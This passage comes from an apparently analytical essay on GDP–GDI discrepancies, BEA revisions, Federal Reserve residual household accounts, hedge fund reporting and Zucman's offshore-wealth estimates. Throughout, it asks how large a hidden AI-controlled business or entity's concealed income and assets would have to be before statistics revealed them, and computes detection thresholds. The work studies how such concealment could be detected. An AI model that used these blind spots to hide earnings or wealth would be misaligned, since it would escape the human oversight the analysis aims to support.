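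Tax evasion is one possible lasting cause of the gap. The MishTalk blog post *Significant Negative Revisions to First Quarter 2026 GDP* (2026) suggests it as a possible reason GDP has exceeded GDI since late 2022, but allows that GDP may be overstated instead. Matthews similarly argues that a growing black economy should widen the gap. But between 1986–1995 and 1996–2005 the average gap fell by 1.8 percentage points, or about $550 billion at 2025 GDP. If evasion were the main cause, the income missing from GDI but present in GDP would have had to shrink by about the same share of GDP. That is possible in principle, and better reporting could have contributed, but the discrepancy itself gives no reason to prefer this explanation.

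The misreported trading gains that CEPR describes inflate GDI when asset prices rise, so they could explain some of the negative years. This fits the late 1990s, when share prices boomed and the gap turned negative, and 2008 and 2009, when the gap was positive after share prices had collapsed. But in 2023 and 2024 share prices rose strongly and the gap was large and positive, so some other error must have outweighed the effect, if the effect was present at all.

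Incomplete income data are another likely cause, at least of gaps in recent years. *Capital Economics' GDP (Q2 3rd Est. & Annual Revision) & Durable Goods (Aug)* describes an annual revision that partly closed the gap by raising GDI more than GDP, mostly because BEA had found more household income. Ordinary income that enters the data late can therefore look like hidden income until the figures are revised.

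These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the discrepancy. The detection threshold depends on how much of the variation an analyst could explain from other data. It is proportional to the standard deviation of what remains unexplained, so explaining half of the variance would lower the one-year threshold only from $557 billion to $394 billion. To reach $100 billion, the analyst would have to explain 97 percent of the variance, and to reach $10 billion, 99.97 percent.

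The 2000 article mentions proposals to remove the discrepancy by distributing it systematically among the entries in the accounts. If BEA did this, GDP and GDI would agree, but the adjustment would also spread a hidden business's missing profit over unrelated entries.

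## How far GDP estimates move when they are revised

BEA revises the figures behind the $557 billion threshold for years, and those revisions offer a second way to look for hidden income. Suppose the front for an AI consultancy reports its whole profit to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) but is too new to appear in the data used for BEA's first estimates. BEA would leave the profit out at first and add it when the tax data arrived. An analyst could notice the addition if it were large compared with BEA's usual revisions.

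### Ordinary revisions, 1999 to 2022

Fixler and colleagues measured those revisions for 1999 to 2022 by comparing BEA's successive estimates of each year's growth with the latest estimate they had. BEA's early annual estimate combines the year's quarterly figures and comes out the following March for GDP and May for GDI. Under the current timetable, the first, second and third annual estimates follow in successive Septembers, which for 2023 means September 2024, 2025 and 2026. BEA then usually doesn't revise the year's figures again until the next comprehensive revision.

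The table gives the mean absolute revision from each estimate to the latest one, in percentage points of yearly growth, not adjusted for inflation.

| Estimate | GDP | GDI | Wages and benefits | Corporate profits | Proprietors' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early annual | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 3.27 |
| First annual | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 3.54 | 3.38 |
| Second annual | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 2.29 | 3.07 |
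| Third annual | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 2.82 |

A revision of 0.38 points to GDP growth matters little to someone setting interest rates, because nominal growth averaged 4.62 percent over the period. But at 2025 GDP of $30.8 trillion, 0.38 percent is about $117 billion and 0.61 percent is about $188 billion, or roughly 12 and 19 of the $10 billion consultancies. These conversions and the thresholds below are calculations from the study's figures, not published estimates. They may be slightly too low, because BEA could still revise the last few years in the study.

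To turn an average revision into a detection threshold, the analyst needs the standard deviation. For a normal distribution centred on zero, this is √(π/2), or about 1.253, times the mean absolute revision. With the same test as before (5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power),

threshold = 2.487 × 1.253 × mean absolute revision

This gives thresholds of $585 billion for GDI and $365 billion for GDP. If the consultancy's customers are businesses, profit it declares late raises only GDI, so the GDI threshold applies. If it sells to households and BEA first learns of the sales from a late survey, GDP rises too, and the lower threshold applies.

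The normal distribution seems a reasonable assumption, since Fixler and colleagues tested the quarterly revisions and could not reject normality. The standard deviations they report are 1.26 times the mean absolute revision for GDI and 1.33 times for GDP, so the formula fits GDI well but makes the GDP threshold a little too low.

### Where a hidden firm's earnings would appear

The front's earnings would enter GDI as corporate profits if it were a company, or as proprietors' income if it were a self-employed person or a partnership. BEA revises the growth of both far more than the growth of total GDI. The revisions to profits are large partly because BEA has little reliable early data on them. A revision of 4.94 percent is $49 billion for every $1 trillion of recorded profits.

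By the same formula, profits declared late would stand out only if they equalled about 15 percent of all corporate profits. The threshold is about 10 percent for proprietors' income, which is the income of unincorporated businesses. Even an analyst who knew to watch that line would therefore probably miss a front that earned 5 percent of the country's proprietors' income.

BEA first uses IRS data in the second annual estimate. The average remaining revision to GDI then falls from 0.48 points to 0.28, and for corporate profits it falls from 3.54 to 2.29. For proprietors' income it barely shrinks, and even the third annual estimate is 2.82 points away from the latest one on average, so BEA must make much of that revision after it has seen tax returns. This might be because tax returns understate proprietors' income so much that the result depends heavily on how BEA estimates the rest.

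The smaller revisions after the second annual estimate would not help an analyst find the consultancy that declares its profit, because BEA has already added that profit by then.

Fixler and colleagues find that the mean absolute revision of annualised growth, from the third quarterly estimate to the latest, is 1.26 percentage points for GDP, 1.91 for GDI and 1.41 for the average of the two. They conclude that the average is more reliable than either measure because BEA revises it no more than GDP or GDI alone, but by these figures BEA revises it less than GDI and more than GDP.

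### The September 2025 update

BEA normally uses IRS tabulations of returns from corporations, sole proprietorships and partnerships in its annual updates, but it "was unable to purchase" them in time for the September 2025 update. A new Census Bureau survey, which replaces seven older business surveys, also came too late. BEA did have new figures on manufacturing, farm income, research spending and the federal budget, and it revised the accounts from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2025.

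The gap between GDP and GDI widened. The table compares the discrepancy as FRED reported it in June 2025, in *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy (Calculated from Components), Transactions*, with the figures it gave a year later, after the update. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the changes use unrounded figures.

| Year | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
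| 2021 | 1.6 | 37.8 | +36.2 |
| 2022 | −75.6 | −0.4 | +75.2 |
| 2023 | 244.6 | 325.9 | +81.2 |
| 2024 | 192.2 | 296.3 | +104.1 |

The two columns come from different Federal Reserve series. The later series agrees with BEA's own percentages in FRED's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP*, which are 1.2% for 2023 and 1.0% for 2024. The earlier series has almost the same title and comes from the same set of accounts, but FRED's notes do not state that the two are identical. So some of the change could come from a difference in how the Federal Reserve calculates them.

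If the series measure the same thing, one update raised the combined discrepancy for 2022 to 2024 by $261 billion, from $361 billion to $622 billion. The missing tax data may have contributed, because BEA had new data on spending but not its usual data on business income. But the new spending figures could also be too high. By contrast, the annual revision that Capital Economics described partly closed the gap.

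The table also shows that growth rates hardly change when BEA revises several years in the same direction. The discrepancy rose by $81 billion for 2023 and $104 billion for 2024, so the change between the two years was revised by only $23 billion, or about 0.08 percent of GDP. The averages of $117 billion and $188 billion, which measure revisions to growth, are therefore a guide to income that is new in a given year. If a business has gone unrecorded for several years, the relevant revision is to the level of GDP or GDI, which can be larger.

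### Late wages and missing prices

Part of the federal government shut down in October and November 2025, which delayed many of the data for the third quarter. According to the technical notes to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), the agency replaced the estimates due in October and November with a single one on 23 December that combined the data and methods of both.

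In that estimate, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent and real GDI at 2.4 percent, a difference of about 0.46 percent over a single quarter. This matches the rise in the discrepancy that FRED showed in January 2026, from 0.79 percent of GDP in the second quarter to 1.25 percent in the third.

By April, the third-quarter discrepancy in FRED's *Gross domestic product* had fallen to 1.0 percent of GDP. The January figure comes from a Federal Reserve series and the April figure from a BEA one, but the two series match after rounding in each of the three preceding quarters, so the fall is almost certainly a revision. Allowing for rounding, the discrepancy shrank by 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP, which is $62 billion to $92 billion at an annual rate, or six to nine of the consultancies.

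The gap must have narrowed because BEA raised its estimate of income. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) revised third-quarter GDP growth up slightly, to 4.4 percent, which on its own would have widened the gap. The most likely source of the extra income is the quarterly count of jobs and wages, which Fixler and colleagues say BEA uses to revise GDI about five months after a quarter ends. The mean absolute revision at that step is 1.60 points of annualised growth, or about 0.40 percent of the quarter's GDI, so a change of 0.2 to 0.3 percent was not unusual.

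An analyst who applied the full-year alarm threshold of 1.2 percent of GDP to this quarter would have raised an alarm in January and withdrawn it by April, because part of the income that seemed to be missing had only arrived late.

The shutdown also prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting consumer prices for October 2025, and later data cannot fill that gap. According to the release reprinted in tED magazine's *BEA Releases 4th Quarter and FY 2025 GDP*, BEA replaced the missing prices with the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the September price index and, presumably, November's. If the index was 100 in September and 101 in November, the October estimate would be about 100.5. If prices had actually jumped to 102 in October and then fallen back, no revision could recover the jump.

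An error in prices matters more for measuring growth than for finding hidden income. BEA converts GDI into real terms with the GDP price index, so the error moves real GDP and real GDI by about the same proportion and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged.

BEA also revised growth only slightly in its third estimate for the quarter of the shutdown. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 0.5 percent, down 0.2 percentage points from the second estimate. The average change from the second estimate to the third is 0.28 points.

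### The September 2026 update

The next annual update could help show whether late income also explains the large gap of 2023. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, the agency planned to add the 2023 IRS tabulations and to use the new Census survey where suitable, but preliminary 2024 tax data would not be available. If a front declared its 2023 profit on time, that profit might therefore not have entered the national accounts until 33 months after the end of that year, and its 2024 profit might still be missing.

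If most of the $326 billion gap between GDP and GDI in 2023 was income that was reported on tax returns but not yet included by BEA, the new data should raise GDI for that year and shrink the gap. If a large gap remains, it is more likely that BEA overestimated spending or that some income was never reported on a tax return. To check, an analyst would have to compare the revised levels of GDP and GDI for 2023, because a revision to recent growth would not show how large the gap still is.

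BEA raised its estimate of real GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 by 0.7 percentage points, two and a half times the average revision at that stage. Financial Express attributes the change mainly to stronger investment, consumer spending and government spending. BEA raised its estimate of GDI growth by only 0.4 points. GDI still grew faster than GDP, so the discrepancy fell during the quarter, but by about 0.1 percent of GDP, not the 0.18 percent implied by the earlier estimates.

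BEA also planned to start using employment in the portfolio management industry to estimate how much of the service consumers buy. This would affect how the accounts treat an AI business even if it declared everything. If a company managed household savings with AI and no staff, its fees would add to nominal GDP but it would add no jobs to the industry, so the accounts would show its growth as higher prices instead of more service.

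### Income that no source ever records

Fixler and colleagues conclude that revisions come mostly from new information, not systematic measurement errors. A September 2026 summary in BEA's *Latest Articles* repeated this view about BEA's state-level figures.

From the early annual estimate to the latest, upward and downward revisions nearly cancel out, leaving a mean revision of only 0.03 points for GDP growth and 0.05 for GDI growth. BEA has raised growth in proprietors' income by more, an average of 0.84 points after the third annual estimate, but chance could easily produce an average of about that size. The equivalent quarterly revisions average 0.77 points, with a standard deviation of 6.40 over the 96 quarters from 1999 to 2022.

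But this evidence does not cover income that BEA never records, like the second baker's cash sales. BEA could be right that its revisions contain no systematic error even if its early and latest estimates were both too low by the same amount every year.

A small average revision is also weak evidence against recent concealment, even if later sources record the hidden income. At 2025 GDP, $100 billion of one year's income, if declared late, would add about 0.33 percentage points to that year's revision but move the study's 24-year average by only 0.014 points. The study also ends in 2022, so it cannot include income that AI systems began to earn afterwards.

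BEA sometimes adds output that all its earlier estimates left out, because in a comprehensive revision it can change what it counts. Fixler and colleagues give the example of business investment in software, which BEA first included in the late 1990s. By 2012 this investment equaled 1.7 percent of GDP, or about $524 billion at 2025 GDP, close to the one-year detection threshold. Once BEA changed its definition, it could estimate the spending from data on an industry that operated openly. A new definition would not help with a consultancy that sells to households and declares nothing, because BEA would still have no record of the sales. BEA could raise its general allowance for misreported income, but it would first need evidence from outside the accounts, such as tax audits, of how much was missing.

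## Hedge funds counted as households in the US Financial Accounts

A hidden AI business that saved its income would accumulate assets such as bank deposits, bonds or shares. These assets could in principle show up in the Financial Accounts, which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) publishes quarterly as statistical release Z.1, even if the business left no trace in GDP or GDI. In practice, the Fed's method of estimating what households own makes them harder to detect.

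### Households own whatever is left over

Families, unlike banks, insurers and mutual funds, do not report their assets to regulators. For many assets, the Federal Reserve therefore takes the total in existence, subtracts the holdings of every sector it has data on, and assigns the remainder to households, a sector that also includes nonprofit organizations. Its *Release Highlights* describes the household estimates as "largely residual, derived from other sectors' data", and its *Technical Q&As* confirms that household holdings of shares and municipal bonds (mostly debts of state and local governments) are calculated this way.

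Suppose that companies have issued $1,000 billion of shares, and that an unidentified entity under an AI system's control holds $50 billion of them.

| Owner | True holding ($ billion) | Recorded holding ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds and insurers | 300 | 300 |
| Mutual funds | 250 | 250 |
| Foreign investors | 200 | 200 |
| Households | 200 | 250 |
| AI-controlled entity | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

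The Fed subtracts the $750 billion in holdings it knows about from the $1 trillion issued and credits households with the remaining $250 billion. Recorded holdings therefore equal the amount issued, and no discrepancy would appear even if the entity held $200 billion of that remainder and families only $50 billion.

The June 2026 release of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* includes a table of instrument discrepancies, the gaps between what borrowers or issuers raised through a type of asset and what lenders or buyers put into it. The table has no line for shares, Treasury securities or municipal bonds.

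### How the Fed found $3.6 trillion of hedge fund assets

Hedge funds pool money from wealthy people and institutions, often borrow to invest more, and face fewer rules than mutual funds. In 2014 the Federal Reserve told a user that the household balance sheet would include the shares and bonds held by a hedge fund based in the United States, but that nobody could distinguish them from those that families held directly. Hedge funds were publicly known, and the Fed knew which sector contained their assets, but the Financial Accounts could not show how large those assets were.

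That information came from a regulatory filing, Form PF. According to the Federal Reserve's *Hedge Funds*, investment advisers must file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if they are registered or required to register, manage at least one private fund, and have at least $150 million in private fund assets. Funds of $500 million or more report quarterly and in more detail, and smaller ones report once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Data Tables* says that a second filing, Form ADV, gives the country in which each fund is based.

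FRED's *Hedge Funds; Total Financial Assets, Level* (2026) shows zero financial assets for domestic hedge funds through the third quarter of 2012, because the Fed had no figures for that period, and $1.14 trillion in the fourth quarter. By September 2025 the total had reached $3.26 trillion. At the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the funds had $3.60 trillion of assets including real estate, of which $1.43 trillion was shares.

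For years the Federal Reserve published its hedge fund estimates in a supplementary table without changing the household figures. On 28 August 2026, it still described most hedge fund assets as part of the household sector, which is calculated as a remainder. On 11 September, it gave hedge funds their own sector, with data starting in late 2012, almost 14 years earlier.

Separating hedge funds from households changes the mix of household assets and debts more than it changes household net worth. At the end of 2025, by the old estimates, the funds had $3.60 trillion of assets and $1.20 trillion of debts, which left $2.39 trillion for their investors. If households owned all the funds, and the old household figures included the funds' debts as well as their assets, the separation would replace those assets and debts on the household balance sheet with $2.39 trillion of hedge fund shares and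 leave household net worth unchanged.

But households are not the only investors, and the Federal Reserve's new table of hedge fund shares also has a line for state and local governments. On the same assumptions, household net worth would fall by about $239 billion, or 0.13 percent, for each tenth of the funds that belongs to other investors. In its release notes, the Fed gives no dollar figure for the effect on households and warns that the new hedge fund estimates use different methods and are not directly comparable with the old ones.

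### Private loans and missing bonds

The Financial Accounts do not assign every missing owner's assets to households. Private credit consists of loans from funds and similar lenders outside the banking system. Until September 2026, the Federal Reserve recorded these loans among the debts of the companies that borrowed, but it had no sector for the domestic funds that made them. It therefore recorded the lenders' missing claims as a discrepancy under "unidentified miscellaneous" assets rather than as household assets, as it explained in February 2026.

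An AI-controlled entity would be easier to notice if it lent companies $50 billion than if it bought $50 billion of their shares. Even then, the discrepancy would show that a lender was missing without identifying it. The Fed removed the private credit funds from this category by adding data about the funds themselves.

In December 2011 the Fed began to use a private company's more complete data on municipal bonds outstanding. This raised the total for early 2004 by about $800 billion, and the Fed attributed the whole increase to households. The Fed estimates household holdings by subtracting other sectors' holdings from the total, so its earlier household figure had been too low by the same amount as the total. Bonds held had matched bonds outstanding even though both figures were wrong.

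### How large the discrepancies are

The Fed also compares each sector's sources of funds, mainly saving and new borrowing, with its uses of funds, which are investment in things such as houses and equipment plus purchases of financial assets. The sector discrepancy is sources minus uses. In its June 2026 release, the Fed put the discrepancy at −$735 billion for households in 2025, which means households appear to have bought $735 billion more in assets than their recorded saving and borrowing could pay for.

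Undeclared income would have this effect. Suppose the AI consultancy from the earlier examples hides $10 billion of income from carmakers and uses it to buy shares from a mutual fund. The mutual fund reports $10 billion fewer shares, so the remainder credited to households rises by $10 billion. Recorded household saving doesn't rise, because the income is undeclared, so the household discrepancy falls by $10 billion. If the consultancy instead earned the money from households through channels that no survey reached, recorded household spending would be $10 billion too low and recorded saving $10 billion too high. The extra saving would seem to pay for the shares, so the discrepancy would not change.

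How well could an analyst pick out such a fall? FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Sector Discrepancy, Transactions* (2026) gives quarterly values at annual rates. Averaging them by year (the calculations here are not published estimates) gives a mean of −$443 billion for 2005–2024 and a standard deviation of $364 billion. The discrepancy was negative in 17 of the 20 years. With the same test as for the gap between GDP and GDI (5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power), the detection threshold is

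2.487 × $364 billion = $905 billion a year

This figure is well above the $557 billion for the GDP–GDI gap, although both tests are meant to detect the same missing income. It is probably too low for today's larger economy, because it counts a dollar of error in 2005 the same as a dollar of error in 2024. Using only the last ten of these years gives $1.04 trillion.

Revisions are another problem. The table shows the household discrepancy, in billions of dollars, in FRED's January 2026 data and the March and June releases. The March figures come from the Federal Reserve.

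| Year | January 2026 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −538.8 | −607.5 | −824.5 |
| 2024 | −1,015.3 | −1,103.0 | −1,075.6 |
| 2025 | | −767.8 | −734.6 |

The test would flag a year if its figure fell below −$1,041 billion. An analyst using it would have cleared 2024 in January and flagged it in March. The figure for 2023 changed by $286 billion over five months, more than two years after that year began.

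A persistent negative discrepancy can also arise without hidden income. If the Fed fails to identify shares that companies or foreigners bought, it attributes those purchases to households as part of the remainder, even though household saving didn't pay for them.

The instrument discrepancies are just as hard to interpret. They totaled −$609 billion in 2025, the same as the sector discrepancies, because both tables break down the same overall mismatch. The largest discrepancy was in security repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans backed by securities. In each year from 2023 to 2025, the growth in recorded lending through these agreements exceeded the growth in recorded borrowing by more than $500 billion. A hidden lender would have made that gap smaller, because its borrowers would report loans that it did not.

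The "miscellaneous" line, where missing private lenders would appear, ranged from −$143 billion to +$396 billion over the same three years. Its quarterly values vary far more. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, it fell from +$2.6 trillion to −$3.0 trillion at annual rates, or by about $1.4 trillion before annualizing.

### Rising prices leave no discrepancy

These discrepancies cover only transactions. If the AI-controlled entity paid $10 billion for shares now worth $50 billion, the other $40 billion is a holding gain, which the Fed records as a revaluation. The gain didn't require anyone to save or borrow, so it doesn't change the sector discrepancy.

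Price changes move total household wealth by trillions of dollars a year, so an unexplained rise in that total would be hard to detect. FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Indirectly Held Corporate Equities; Asset, Revaluation* (2026) covers shares that households own through mutual funds, pension plans and insurance. Price changes added about $3.1 trillion to the value of these shares in 2025, more than four times the household discrepancy. They reduced it by $627 billion in the first quarter and raised it by $1.9 trillion in the second.

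According to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), household net worth rose by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, to $195.9 trillion, and shares accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase. That is about three times the total assets of domestic hedge funds at the end of 2025. A 1 percent change in share prices now changes household wealth by about $740 billion, almost 15 times the entity's holding.

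### What size of holding would be noticeable

When the Fed calculates household holdings of shares and bonds as the remainder after counting other sectors, a hidden holding of any size can go undetected, as long as families' true holdings are smaller than the household figure by the same amount. Hedge funds owned more than $1 trillion when the Fed first had data on them, and it had not been possible to tell from the discrepancies in the accounts how much of the household sector's holdings were theirs.

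A threshold exists only for certain flows. Undeclared income that went into shares would have to reach about $900 billion in one year to show in the household discrepancy. New loans by a hidden lender would probably have to reach several hundred billion dollars in a year, judging by the miscellaneous line, but its three annual values are too few for a proper estimate.

The Fed's totals could show how many shares existed and how many were left after subtracting the known holders, but not how the remainder was split between families and hedge funds. The SEC obtained the missing information through Form PF, which required advisers to report what each fund owned and owed. A survey of what families own could also help by showing that they reported fewer shares than the remainder implies, but it too would require new information from owners.

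This kind of reporting applies above a size set by rule. For Form PF, that size is $150 million, about 1/6,000 of the $905 billion threshold. Form PF still might not cover an AI-controlled entity that invested only its own money, because hedge funds by definition pool money from investors. If an AI-controlled entity did file, the Fed would move its assets from households to hedge funds, where they would look like any other fund's. If the entity were based in the Cayman Islands, the Fed would count its American shares as foreign-owned.

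## Offshore wealth and the errors in international accounts

The international accounts cover each country's dealings with the rest of the world. An analyst would need them to check whether any other country counts the Cayman entity's American shares among its residents' assets.

### Why the entries should sum to zero

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets the rules for these accounts, and the notes to its *Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Statistics* (2025) summarize them. Each transaction, like the $100 software sale in the first section, produces a credit and a debit of the same size, so total credits equal total debits.

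Trade, investment income and transfers such as gifts go into the current account, and purchases and sales of assets go into the financial account. A small capital account covers items such as cancelled debts. A country that earns more abroad than it spends there must end up with more foreign assets or fewer foreign debts, and this improvement is its net lending. With complete records, net lending would equal the current and capital balances combined. Net errors and omissions are the difference:

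net errors and omissions = net lending in the financial account − (current account balance + capital account balance)

The table applies this to the United States, using BEA's *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026), and to China, using figures from its State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars for 2025.

| | United States | China |
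|---|---|---|
| Current account balance | −1,177.1 | 735.0 |
| Capital account balance | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Net lending in the financial account | −1,302.6 | 773.3 |
| Net errors and omissions | −126.6 | 38.5 |

BEA calls its balancing entry a statistical discrepancy, but it is separate from the gap between GDP and GDI. The US deficit implies net borrowing of $1,176.0 billion from foreigners, but the financial records show $1,302.6 billion. The extra $126.6 billion might have paid for foreign assets that Americans never reported, or for imports that BEA missed. Or BEA may have overestimated foreign investment in the United States.

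China's entry has the opposite sign, because the country recorded more new foreign assets than its earnings could explain. The entry is small compared with China's current account receipts of $4.5 trillion in 2025. Some errors offset each other within the year, since the entry was −$9.0 billion in the fourth quarter and must therefore have totalled +$47.5 billion over the first three. SAFE's published balances imply an entry of about +27 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026.

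### A threshold for money leaving the United States

If the front for the AI consultancy wires its declared profit to an unreported foreign account, US net errors and omissions fall by that amount.

This entry averaged −$13 billion a year from 1999 to 2025, with a standard deviation of $77 billion. The test from the earlier sections, with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power, gives a detection threshold of 2.487 × $77 billion, or about $191 billion in one year. That is about a third of the $557 billion threshold for the gap between GDP and GDI. Moving $10 billion would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6.5 percent. The thresholds here are calculations from BEA's series, not published estimates.

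Waiting also helps more than it did with GDP and GDI, because a high value in one year does little to predict the next year's value (the correlation between neighbouring years is −0.15). If the years are independent and the analyst estimates the baseline from the 17 years before, ten years of data lower the threshold to about $76 billion a year, but by then the front would have moved $760 billion.

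These thresholds depend on figures that BEA still revises. An analyst applying the one-year test would have flagged 2023 before BEA's June 2026 update, but would flag 2019 instead after it. BEA also changed the figure for 2024 from +$53.2 billion to −$49.9 billion.

The update lowered the entry in every year from 1999 to 2022, by an average of $16 billion. The main cause in most of those years was a better method of estimating air fares and sea freight, which raised recorded exports of transport services. If BEA had made such a change only to recent years, the change could have looked like a small, steady outflow of hidden money.

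Quarterly figures are much noisier. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Statistical discrepancy* (2026), the discrepancy went from +$184 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to −$173 billion in the second. These are quarterly amounts, not annual rates.

All of these flows are small compared with what Americans own and owe abroad. BEA put US residents' foreign financial assets at $46.97 trillion at the end of June 2026 and their liabilities to foreigners at $69.39 trillion. A 1 percent error in the assets would be $470 billion, more than twice the one-year threshold. The net position worsened by $1.15 trillion during the quarter, while the current account deficit was $246 billion. Changes in prices and exchange rates probably account for most of the difference.

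### The world's accounts do not balance either

One country's export is another's import, so the current accounts of all countries should sum to zero. In 2024 they summed to almost +$500 billion, according to *Large Current Account Discrepancies are Persistent at the Global Level* (Gavrilovic, Gweder and colleagues, 2025), written for the IMF. Most of the surplus was in services, where recorded exports exceeded recorded imports.

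A hidden AI business could make the global accounts look more accurate. If a consultancy abroad concealed $10 billion of sales to American carmakers and the carmakers reported the payments, global statistics would include $10 billion of imports without matching exports, and the recorded surplus in services would shrink by that amount.

For investment income, by contrast, Howell (2025), in *Findings of the Task Team on Global Asymmetries*, shows that countries have consistently recorded paying out more than they received. Hidden wealth could cause this, because a company's country records the dividends it pays to foreigners, while a tax evader's country may never learn that the evader received them.

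The world's assets and liabilities don't match either. A claim on a foreigner should be an asset in one country and a liability in another. The world's net position should be slightly positive, because the gold bullion in government reserves is an asset with no matching liability. But Gavrilovic and colleagues put the net position at −$7.5 trillion for 2024, made up of −$10.2 trillion in advanced economies and +$2.7 trillion elsewhere. *Allocating Missing Foreign Wealth And Missing Foreign Income* (2024), a technical note from the World Inequality Lab, calls negative foreign wealth for the whole world logically impossible and says the usual explanation is wealth that rich people own through tax havens.

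### A French owner, a Swiss bank and an American share

That explanation owes much to the economist Gabriel Zucman. His article *The Missing Wealth of Nations* (2013), also the first chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the World Distribution of Wealth* (2013), studies portfolio securities. These are bonds, fund shares and holdings of company shares too small to count as direct investment (roughly, under 10 percent of a company).

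Suppose a woman in France owns $1 million of American shares and keeps them in an account at a Swiss bank. International accounts assign an asset to the country where its owner lives, wherever the bank is.

| Country | What it should record | What it does record |
|---|---|---|
| France | An asset of $1 million | Nothing |
| Switzerland | Nothing | Nothing |
| United States | A liability of $1 million to France | A liability of $1 million to Switzerland |
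| World assets minus liabilities | 0 | −$1 million |

Suppose a French resident holds shares in an American company through a Swiss bank. French statisticians learn what households own by surveying banks in France, so they miss the shares. The Swiss bank reports them to the Swiss National Bank, which correctly leaves them out of Switzerland's accounts because a foreigner owns them and a foreign company issued them. American statisticians know that the shares are in foreign hands, because most US securities end up on the books of one central depository, but they can trace them only to the Swiss bank, not to its customer.

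If the shares pay a dividend of $30,000 into the Swiss account, the United States records income paid to a foreigner. France records neither the income nor the larger bank balance, so its net errors and omissions don't change. The mismatch appears only when someone compares French and US records.

If the owner originally wired the money to Switzerland, that transfer would have lowered France's net errors and omissions. Zucman describes two ways to avoid this. The owner can buy the shares through a bank at home and later move them to a foreign bank, which distorts the record of what residents own but not the record of what they bought. The owner can also carry banknotes, gold or diamonds across the border, which leaves no trace in the accounts.

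### How Zucman estimated the missing wealth

To turn this mismatch into an estimate, Zucman needed the portfolio assets and liabilities of almost every country. Let *L*(*j*) be the portfolio liabilities that country *j* records, and *A*(*i*, *j*) the securities from country *j* that statisticians can trace to owners in country *i*. The missing wealth is then

missing wealth = sum of *L*(*j*) over all countries − sum of *A*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of countries

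This works if countries measure their liabilities accurately and also measure the securities that belong to institutions or that households keep in banks at home. Whatever is left over should then belong to households that use foreign banks.

Zucman found $40 trillion of liabilities in cross-border securities at the end of 2008, but only $35.5 trillion of assets. The missing $4.5 trillion was more than a tenth of all such securities. Households also keep deposits in tax havens. Zucman assumed that deposits made up a quarter of offshore wealth everywhere, as they did in Switzerland, and estimated total offshore wealth at $5.9 trillion, or 8 percent of the world's household financial wealth. About three-quarters of it was missing from official statistics.

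Switzerland provided a separate check, because it was the only tax haven that published the value of the securities foreigners kept in its banks. At the end of 2008, foreigners held $1.5 trillion of non-Swiss securities there, about a third of Zucman's worldwide gap. Both totals were roughly two-thirds shares, including fund shares, and one-third bonds.

The Swiss figures also gave a reason to look for the rest in Luxembourg funds. Switzerland withheld a 35 percent tax from income paid by Swiss companies, and owners could recover it only by declaring the income at home. Luxembourg withheld no tax from the dividends its funds paid abroad. A French tax evader therefore had good reason to buy a Luxembourg fund through a Swiss bank. Fund shares made up half of foreigners' portfolios in Switzerland, and more than half of the roughly 8,000 funds registered for sale there came from Luxembourg.

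Zucman then calculated the gap separately for each country that issued securities. For about 90 percent of countries, liabilities matched the assets that other countries reported. Luxembourg had about $2 trillion of liabilities in fund shares and other equities, but Zucman could find owners for only $1.1 trillion. Luxembourg, Ireland and the Cayman Islands together accounted for 48 percent of the worldwide gap.

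### Could ordinary errors explain the gap?

One objection to the method is that it attributes every statistical error to tax havens. Zucman replies by pointing to which assets are missing. Careless reporting might leave out assets of any kind, but much of the missing wealth was in the kind of fund that foreigners were known to own through Swiss banks. This match is better evidence than the $4.5 trillion total alone, because the Swiss data weren't used to calculate the total.

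The pattern could have other explanations. Pension funds and insurers use fund centres too, not just tax evaders, and if their home countries missed some of these holdings, Luxembourg's fund shares would also seem to have no owners. Zucman considers institutions an unlikely explanation for the Swiss accounts, because keeping foreign securities in a Swiss bank gave them no tax or regulatory advantage, but this doesn't rule out errors in the reporting of institutions' holdings elsewhere.

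Some countries also published too little data. Zucman had to assume how much of China's reserves was in securities, leaving an uncertainty of $100 billion to $200 billion. He estimated that Middle Eastern oil exporters accounted for about 10 percent of the missing wealth, or roughly $450 billion. He had only partial data on Cayman Islands hedge funds, but he estimated their assets and liabilities by the same method, so an error would affect both equally and leave the gap unchanged.

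Other errors made the gap too small. The United States did not subtract short positions (bets on falling prices, made by selling borrowed securities) from its recorded assets, so those assets were slightly too high. Zucman also cites larger published estimates of offshore wealth than his own: $6.7 trillion for 2008 from the Boston Consulting Group, $11.5 trillion for 2005 from the Tax Justice Network, and about $12 trillion for 2007 from a book by Palan and co-authors. He leaves open whether assets outside his estimate, such as houses and works of art, explain the difference.

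Zucman claims only that his method gives the right order of magnitude, and the evidence supports that. It does not show that hidden household wealth was $4.5 trillion instead of, say, $4 trillion. This matters for a threshold because the $500 billion difference is ten times the $50 billion holding of the AI-controlled entity in the previous section.

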